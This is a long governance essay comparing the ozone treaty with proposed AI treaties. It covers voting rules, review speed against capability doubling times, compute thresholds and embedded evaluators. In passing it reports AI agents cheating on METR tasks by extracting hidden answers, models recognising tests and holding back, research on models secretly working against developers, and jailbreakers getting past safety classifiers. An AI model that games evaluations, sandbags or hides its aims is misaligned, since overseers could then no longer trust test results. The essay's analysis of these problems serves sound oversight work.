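It is still early to judge, because the ozone treaty's Parties took almost three years after signing it to agree to tighten it for the first time, and the AI Act, which became law in mid-2024, is not yet that old. But when the treaty was as old as the act is now, its Parties had received a full set of assessments and were negotiating the changes they would adopt in London. The AI Act's first full evaluation is not due until 2029.

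### Who would decide under the proposed treaties?

Nobody has agreed on an AI treaty with binding limits on training, but several researchers have drafted or outlined one. Nearly all of them expect the initial limits to be wrong, so they include a way to change them. They disagree about who should be able to make those changes.

Besides their scientific commission, Ho and colleagues proposed an organisation that would set international safety standards and perhaps check whether countries complied. They did not specify its voting rule. Countries would decide for themselves whether to adopt the standards, so the organisation could not bind a state that disagreed, although a state that refused might lose access to advanced AI or to foreign markets for its products.

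Scholefield and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement in March 2025. Under their "conditional" treaty, a model above a compute threshold would need audits throughout its development. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country where it was being built would have to make sure development paused.

That gives technical bodies a power that the ozone panels have never had. The institutes would probably disagree, since each belongs to a government, and the proposed treaty has no voting rule to settle disagreements. Existing proposals for a starting threshold range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. If the American institute preferred the top of that range and the British one the bottom, it would be unclear how to choose between them and whether a dissenting state would be bound.

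Scholefield and colleagues also review other proposals that focus on how often to revise thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators may need to update their threshold every couple of months.

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose the upper figure partly because it is slightly below the compute developers had used for models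 near the frontier in 2025.

Like the ozone treaty, the draft treaty has a quick procedure for changing technical limits and a separate one for amending the treaty itself. A technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose new thresholds as it learned more. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

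Suppose a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP produced an unexpectedly dangerous model, and on 1 March the director-general lowered the threshold for banned runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Every member country would have to obey immediately. If either the United States or China withheld its approval, the threshold would return to 10²⁴ at the end of the month. Inspectors from both countries would still have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing, so either country could block similar runs one at a time.

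Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them. The other members could make recommendations, but the council could ignore them. The draft has no explicit rule binding a member that disagrees, but it includes no ratification step or right to object, so presumably that member would be bound. A country that joined would be accepting whatever two other governments later agreed on, including new duties. This goes much further than the Montreal Protocol, where an amendment binds only the Parties that ratify it.

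Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that fewer decision-makers can act faster, and that an agreement without the United States and China would fail anyway. They also argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That is true, but a member could also use its veto to block the tightening of a limit that has become too weak.

All the members would meet at a review conference every three years, whereas the ozone treaty's members meet every year. The conference would assess how the agreement was working, but the council would keep the power to change it. Scher and colleagues concede that three years may be too long for AI.

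The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, has a version with quite different politics, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other countries help elect. The director-general has the same thirty-day power. The council then has 24 hours to reach consensus on whether to keep the change, and if it can't, a simple majority of those voting decides.

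No government has a veto over technical limits in this draft. The council can meet with ten members present, so if all ten voted, six governments could set a limit for the whole world, even if the United States or China objected. An amendment, by contrast, needs every member's acceptance or, if the council recommends it, 90 days without a rejection from any member. This second route resembles the tacit acceptance that governments use for shipping rules, except that one objection blocks the change for everybody.

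Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments. But the Protocol lets either developing or industrial countries, as a group, block an adjustment. A country would probably accept a rule like that more readily than it would trust a council on which it may not have a seat.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how members would agree to loosen a limit once AI had become safer. Finke surveyed eight agreements, including the Vienna Convention together with the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set specific conditions for when it would end. Finke's proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to study the ozone problem before they agreed on any limits. Because AI develops faster, Finke would limit training compute at the start and postpone only the decision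 about how to relax the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for doing so.

Under Finke's proposal, that organisation's experts would make proposals and the members would decide, as in the ozone treaty. Members might disagree with the experts about how to weigh mass unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI, and they would be less likely to join if they had to accept the experts' answer. All members would have to agree, though Finke mentions letting a smaller group of them decide.

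If governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to train larger models would only have to refuse every proposal, including the extension, and wait for the limit to expire. The 1987 ozone text had the opposite default, since the 50% cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to cancel it.

| Proposal | Who could change the limits | Decision rule | Is a dissenting state bound? |
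|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | International standards organisation | Left open | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | None given | Unclear |
| Scher and colleagues | Director-general for 30 days, then the council | Consensus of the United States and China | Apparently yes, unless it is on the council |
| If Anyone Builds It | Director-general for 30 days, then a 15-member council | Simple majority | Apparently yes |
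| Finke | The members | Agreement of all | No change without its consent |

A state that dislikes a decision can also leave. Finke would let members withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, the members would have time to respond.

Scher and colleagues' proposal would make leaving much harder than it is under the Montreal Protocol. A country would have to give a year's notice, as under the Protocol, and during that year hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. By contrast, a country that left the Montreal Protocol would face a ban on trade in the listed chemicals.

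## Could such a procedure move fast enough for AI?

A limit that suits today's AI models may be too weak by the time it becomes law. How much too weak depends on the number of months from the first evidence to legal force (L) and the number of months the regulated capability takes to double (d). When the rule arrives, the capability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a rule takes a year to make and the capability doubles every six months, the capability will be four times what it was when someone noticed the problem by the time the rule is ready.

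### The ozone timetable applied to AI

The ozone panels have up to 12 months to write a report. Proposals must then circulate for six months before the meeting, and the London adjustments took about eight months from agreement to legal force. That makes L about 26 months. The actual London round took about 28 months from when the panels were set up. If governments acted without waiting for a new report, L would be about 14 months. Companies usually get more time to comply after a limit becomes law.

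The usual choice for d is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tracked since 2025. The first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) used more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. MIT Technology Review gave a figure of four months that November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

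| Doubling time | Growth in 26 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 times | 4 times |
| 131 days | 66 times | 10 times |
| 4 months | 90 times | 11 times |
| 89 days | about 480 times | 28 times |

In the 1980s, before the ozone treaty, world output of the two main CFCs was growing by about 6% a year, or about 13% over 26 months. The same procedure would let the AI problem grow at least thirteenfold in that time.

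### What the doubling time measures

METR hires skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it was 320 minutes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

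An agent can be unreliable even on tasks within its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the original paper, horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

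The measure is least reliable for the newest models, because there are few long tasks to test them on. In January the set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Agents also cheat, for instance by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three horizons, none of which it called robust: about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

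The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR changed its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Does ordinary work show the same growth?

Critics say the horizon overstates AI's abilities because real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In METR's newer tests, agents asked to design evaluations for its researchers produced none that the staff considered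 useful, though the best designs had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Another criticism is that a fixed 50% pass mark may underrate agents, because people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares agents' reliability with that of humans at each task length, and finds a horizon that rises much more steeply.

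The lag calculation depends only on the growth rate. If every real-world horizon were a thirty-third of METR's but doubled just as often, a late limit would be out of date by the same factor. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If the horizon for ordinary research work doubled every year, it would grow about 4.5-fold in 26 months. That is still a large gap, but a cautious first limit could allow for it. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

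OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, working without help, the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. These figures, the best known from inside a company, are easy to misread as a doubling time of seven months. The success rate can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would bring it to 184%. A success rate rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, even if the agents keep improving as fast as before.

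Odds are safer to extrapolate than percentages. The agents' odds of success nearly tripled, from 23:77 to 46:54. Another rise by the same factor would bring the success rate to about 71% in May 2027, and one more would bring it to 87% that December. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the average also depends on what researchers ask the agents to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. At those rates, the average would be 52% if researchers assigned equal numbers of the two jobs and about 66% if they assigned three checks for every coding task, even if the agents did not improve.

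### If progress speeds up

The formula treats d as constant, but there is some evidence that it is shrinking. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports both estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check them properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate of speed also rests on an index of test scores, so it doesn't translate directly into a doubling time for task length.

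If d did halve, though, from seven months to three and a half, the growth factor over the 26-month lag would be squared, rising from 13 to about 170. Continuing acceleration would be worse. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, there would be about ten doublings in 26 months. Capability would then grow about a thousandfold, compared with ninetyfold if every doubling took four months.

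Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but considers a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable" because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains.

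### How much delay is tolerable?

Turned around, the formula gives the longest delay that still gets a rule into force in time:

longest tolerable L = d × log₂(M)

Here M is the safety margin, the factor by which the capability can grow between the first evidence and the point where serious harm begins. With a margin of eight, the capability can double three times before that point. This takes 21 months if each doubling takes seven months, 13 months if it takes 131 days, and 9 months if it takes 89 days. The full ozone timetable is too slow in every case, and the version without a new report is fast enough only if doubling takes seven months.

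Nobody knows the margin, M, for AI. The ozone negotiators had none left, since the Antarctic hole had opened before anyone reported it. Their lateness was tolerable because the damage built up over decades and each year's delay did limited harm.

Some harms from AI may be like that. If agents make online fraud a little cheaper every month, a rule that arrives a year late allows a year of extra fraud, but governments can still bring the level down. A late AI rule even has one advantage over a late CFC rule, since a government can restrict a model already in use but can't remove CFCs from the stratosphere. This works only if the developer hasn't published the model and nobody has stolen it. Timing matters much more for the theft of a model, an attack on a power grid or the loss of control over an AI system, because a rule that arrives afterwards may be too late to protect anything.

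A gradual takeoff therefore leaves room for review, provided that the cycle takes months rather than years and governments start with a margin. A sudden jump leaves no room, because a review cycle begins with evidence, and the evidence would arrive at the same time as the danger. Scher and colleagues fear that once AIs do the research themselves, they could produce vastly more capable successors within months or a few years. If that took three months, a procedure six times as fast as the ozone treaty's would still finish too late.

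Some researchers measure how long a task an AI model can manage without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that this limit would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In a later test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that OpenAI's new model could probably already manage 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set. But a regulator who had planned around the forecast would have lost several years of expected warning with a single release.

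### Ways to shorten the wait

An invented example shows the benefit of the alternatives. Suppose governments decide that an agent able to complete 160-hour hacking tasks is too dangerous unless its developer has protected it against theft. Suppose also that the best agent today can complete 20-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every four months. An agent will then be able to complete 160-hour tasks in a year.

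| Design | Time from evidence to legal force | Best agent's horizon when the rule begins |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone timetable | 26 months | 1,810 hours |
| Ozone timetable without a new report | 14 months | 226 hours |
| Faster report and shorter notice | 9 months | 95 hours |
| Standing body with delegated power | 4 months | 40 hours |
| Trigger set at 80 hours | 6 weeks after an agent reaches 80 hours | 104 hours |
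| Provisional measure | 1 week | 21 hours |
| Limit set in advance | None | Already in force |

Shorter notice alone achieves little. If governments cut the notice of a proposal to one month and the wait after agreement to two, but the panel still took a year, the total would be 15 months and the best agent would be at about 270 hours. Getting the total down to nine months would also require the panel to report in six. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a similar pace, with half-yearly reports from working groups, updates six months later and special reports on urgent topics. In return, the plan would have let a council of governments rewrite passages of the main yearly report by a two-thirds vote, which the ozone panels don't allow. A faster procedure also gives companies less time to prepare. If protecting a model against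 theft takes a year of work, many developers won't be ready for a rule that takes effect after nine months.

A standing body could act faster because it need not wait for a conference. The four months in the table allow two for study, one for a decision and one for notice. But governments without a seat on the body would have to trust its decisions, and its mistakes would reach companies just as quickly. Giving lawmakers a chance to object would add to the delay, by three to six months if they copied the EU's procedure.

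With a trigger, governments negotiate in advance. They might agree now that once any agent passes 80 hours in an outside test, the duty to protect such models begins a month later. If testing took two weeks, about the minimum METR needs, the duty would apply when the best agent was at 104 hours, well below the danger point. Governments would need the ordinary procedure only once, to adopt the trigger.

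The weakness of an 80-hour trigger is the measurement. METR's three readings would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far below the threshold, just below it, or at more than three times the threshold, depending on how the testers counted cheating. A company with a release planned would argue for the lowest reading. The agreement would have to settle such questions in advance, perhaps by using the highest plausible reading unless the developer can show that it is wrong. That would sometimes impose the duty on a model that didn't need it.

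Provisional measures take effect almost at once but expire, like the thirty-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Under the ozone timetable, a thirty-day measure would need about 25 renewals before the permanent rule took effect, and opponents could end it by delaying a single renewal. It would work better with a standing body, which could reach a permanent decision after three or four renewals. The main drawback is false alarms, because a regulator who has twice frozen a harmless model may hesitate to act again.

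Setting the limit in advance removes the wait, as the ozone treaty did by scheduling cuts years ahead. In the example, governments using the full ozone timetable would have had to start 14 months ago, when the best agent's time horizon was less than two hours. They would have been relying on a forecast, and recent forecasts have been poor. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March a model had scored about 12 hours, though with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. If the horizon in the example doubled every three months instead of four, the best agent would reach 160 hours in nine months rather than twelve.

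Governments can allow for such errors by setting the limit low, which means regulating many models that turn out to be harmless. Scher and colleagues accept that trade-off because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms also weaken a limit on compute over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 5 × 10²³ after one year and 2.5 × 10²³ after two to stay equally strict. Governments could write those reductions into the original agreement.

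Now suppose the next agent jumps from 20 hours to 400. The standing body would act four months after the danger began. The trigger would be six weeks late, unless the agreement also barred developers from using or releasing a new model until someone had tested it. A limit on training compute could stop developers from building the model, but only if the jump came from a larger training run. A better algorithm might produce the same jump with a run under the limit, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research.

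## Does AI meet the conditions that made the ozone treaty work?

On 16 September 2024, Tom Dlal wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks from AI, that the Montreal Protocol was one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One commenter objected that the treaty had solved an "exceptionally easy problem", since only a few factories made CFCs and their users could easily switch to something else. Another replied that frontier AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies in one country, so governments could pause it for a while if they wanted to.

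Longer works are split in the same way. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes to halt the riskiest AI development through national bans and an international body, and cites the ozone treaty as a precedent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, credit the treaty's success to scientific agreement, available substitutes and payments to poorer countries. They expect AI to be harder to regulate because it moves faster and involves more actors, who compete with one another. Which view is right depends largely on how many of the conditions that helped the treaty also hold for AI.

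### Can officials count what they want to limit?

A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever makes it, so an official with production and customs figures can estimate how much harm a country's CFCs will do.

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a weighted tonne. A developer can calculate it from its own records:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

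A company that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's. An inspector could check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills.

But better algorithms and training data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation every year, so Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one below the level companies now use.

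Suppose that each year companies use four times as much compute and better methods make each operation three times as useful. Together these have the same effect as a twelvefold increase in compute. If the methods start to improve 36-fold a year instead, the combined increase becomes 144-fold. Since 144 is 12 × 12, companies now make a year's worth of the old progress in six months, but an official who counts only operations still sees fourfold growth a year.

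Something like this may already be happening. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's doubled pace of progress (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The size of the speed-up is less certain. It ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

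Governments could try to weight each computing operation by how much it achieves, as the ozone treaty weights each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, and update the weights regularly. They would need a separate weight for each AI company, because each has its own training methods. The treaty can use one weight for CFC-11 because the chemical is the same whichever factory makes it. AI companies also keep their training methods secret, and officials would have to learn them to set the weights.

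They could instead limit what a model can do, such as copying itself or carrying out cyberattacks unaided. Finke thinks such limits might reflect the danger more accurately, but points out that nobody has defined capability levels that would withstand evasion.

Test results are harder to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Unusually tidy tasks or obviously invented files can reveal the test. A reassuring result could then mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised the test. A model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the skill or may have held back. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this "evaluation awareness" as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough.

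OpenAI partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests by replaying earlier users' conversations with a new model before releasing it, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). The model is less likely to recognise this as a test, and OpenAI used the method to find one kind of misbehaviour before release. But a capability threshold depends on the most a model can do, including things few users ever ask for, and replayed conversations mainly show how it usually behaves.

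Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The ozone treaty's members also have measurement disputes, most stubbornly over HFC-23, but they agree on the unit and argue about how many tonnes escaped.

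### How long does the frontier stay small?

A fairly small number of chemical companies, including DuPont, made the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply by regulating their factories. Few companies can train a frontier AI model either, but others are close behind. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when it released its V4 model in April 2026. If the leading American companies alone paused, they might gain the world about half a year, or longer if their pursuers depend on copying them.

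DeepSeek and several other developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model, copy it and train away its safeguards. Closing CFC factories eventually stopped CFC use because users had to keep buying new supplies, but closing an AI company would not stop people from using copies of a model it had already published.

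Control over the hardware is more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A chip factory resembles a CFC factory more closely than an AI company does, since it makes a physical product that officials can count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that many proposals focus on this supply chain, though they compare chips with the materials for nuclear bombs rather than with CFCs. But chips last for years, so a limit on new ones would leave the old ones running, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

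### Is there a safer product to switch to?

Chemists could look for substitutes for CFCs because destroying ozone played no part in keeping food cold or cleaning circuit boards. With AI, the useful ability is sometimes also the dangerous one. For example, an agent that finds software flaws so its owner can fix them can also find them for an attacker.

Narrower systems could replace general ones in some uses. A hospital that needs only its X-rays read could use a program that does nothing else and so cannot plan a cyberattack. *MAGIC* argues that its proposed ban would not affect most current AI development. But a company that wants one agent to handle many kinds of office work has no narrow equivalent to buy.

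Another possible substitute is a general model with better safeguards, but it is hard to prove that the safeguards are reliable. Finke describes an experiment from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which paid testers tried to get past filters that block harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, although many got some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. AI safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, whereas a company that replaces a refrigerant only has to show that the new gas is safe in normal use.

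Supporters of the analogy can reply that CFC substitutes weren't ready in 1987 either. The prospect of limits revived research on them, and a binding rule might do the same for AI safety research. The substitutes also didn't have to be perfect. *MAGIC* praises the switch to "safer HFC technology", but governments later had to limit HFCs too.

But chemists already knew most of the molecules they ended up using, while AI researchers have no similar list of known solutions. Some hope to prove mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits, but Finke notes that many developers treat this as out of reach.

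### What would restraint cost?

The EPA expected the 1987 controls to cost the United States $21 billion, a little over $60 billion in today's money, spread over many decades. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that investors recently put about $110 billion into private American AI companies in a single year, and that Chinese AI investment was due to reach $98 billion in 2025. A limit on frontier models would not wipe out all that investment, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but governments would be restraining a far more important industry.

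Rivalry between countries may matter more than money. CFCs gave no country a decisive advantage over its enemies, but the United States and China both hope AI will give them one. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They also think China cannot accept inspectors who need access to secret model weights and training methods. Counting CFCs did not require access to comparable secrets.

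They conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance and agreeing on "red lines". The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, because governments signed it before scientists had proved what caused the hole over Antarctica. But the discovery of the hole had already frightened people, and it is unclear what would frighten people about AI in the same way without doing great harm.

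In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) doubts that competition makes restraint impossible. Societies have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace also argues that if an AI system would probably destroy the people who built it, building it is in nobody's interest, so a country gives up nothing by holding back.

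That argument's weakness is that it requires governments to believe in the danger. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 50% and its rival thinks it is 1%, the rival will see restraint as a lost opportunity. Few of Grace's examples involve a country that feared its enemy would win a decisive advantage by going first. But beliefs can change, and American policy on CFCs changed with officials' beliefs in the 1980s. Finke argues that countries accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as an intrusion on their sovereignty, because they thought nuclear war was a real danger.

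Some AI companies have begun to ask for limits, as DuPont did in 1986. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", and in December proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, according to a letter to a British parliamentary committee from the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business (White, 2026). Like DuPont, Anthropic would benefit if a law slowed its competitors along with it. But DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes for the product it was giving up, and it is less clear what an AI company would sell instead.

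### Would AI companies give honest advice?

In Parson's account, industry engineers gave the ozone treaty's panels good advice because their employers already had to cut CFCs and needed help. Frontier AI developers have legal duties in the EU and California to assess risks and report incidents, but no government has set a limit they would need competitors' help to meet. If Parson is right, a panel of the developers' engineers would have little reason to be frank.

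A firm deadline for protecting AI models against theft might create similar conditions to those that made the ozone treaty work. All the developers would face the same difficult problem, and companies selling security products would have an interest in pointing out each other's exaggerated claims.

Companies have instead begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get "employee-like" access. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

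In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give further details.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
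| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | A second study, of its monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo, for instance, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be left out, but it cannot ask for a finding to be left out simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but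 thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and compares Goodfire's part to contract work.

Even so, these evaluators can learn things that outsiders could not. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. The evaluators' terms have also improved. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, METR was publicly questioning whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

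Readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic made many removals from METR's study of its research, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. When the chair of the parliamentary committee asked about the removals, White declined to provide the missing information and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

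TEAP's experts were not independent, but their conflicting interests kept them honest. Anthropic instead looks for evaluators who have no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. That makes sense for finding out whether a company is hiding a problem, but it doesn't produce the kind of joint judgement TEAP gave governments about how much a whole industry could change by a certain date. METR now works inside two rival companies and could perhaps begin to compare them if its agreements allow it, but no government with the power to set a limit has asked it to.

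### What could take the place of the trade ban?

Control of chips could give countries a reason to join an AI treaty, as the ban on trade in CFCs did for the ozone treaty. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold chips from non-members. O'Keefe modelled it on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, but it also resembles the ozone treaty's combination of limits, a fund and a trade ban.

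Like the ozone ban, a chip ban would work best on countries that have to import the product. China makes some of its own AI chips, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, so China has less to fear from a ban. Members could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined and accepted inspections, but the United States would then be supplying its main rival with chips it has tried to withhold.

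Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced countries could worsen global inequality. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The ozone treaty reassured poorer countries by giving them money, the power to block decisions they opposed as a group, and ten extra years to comply. An AI treaty could copy the money and the voting rule. Extra time would be riskier, because one country could use it to build the system that the others had agreed not to build.

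Governments can also require foreign companies that sell in their markets to follow their AI rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. But this gives the EU little influence over a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally, or that a foreign army uses.

Finke assumes that members would have no physical means of stopping a violator and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation works better if countries with advanced AI still need to trade with the others. Some researchers have proposed a stronger guarantee, in which members would hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware and could shut it down by withholding them. Countries would have to install that system first, and each would be giving its rivals the power to shut down its data centres.

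Other people want to borrow only parts of the ozone treaty, such as measurable thresholds that trigger legal duties, or a penalty for leaving. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), for example, recommends using the treaty's mix of rewards and penalties in computer security. Hatz defends such borrowing even when two technologies differ greatly, because a comparison can also show what won't work or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. But the parts depend on one another. A threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, and a penalty for leaving has little effect on a country that needs nothing from the members.

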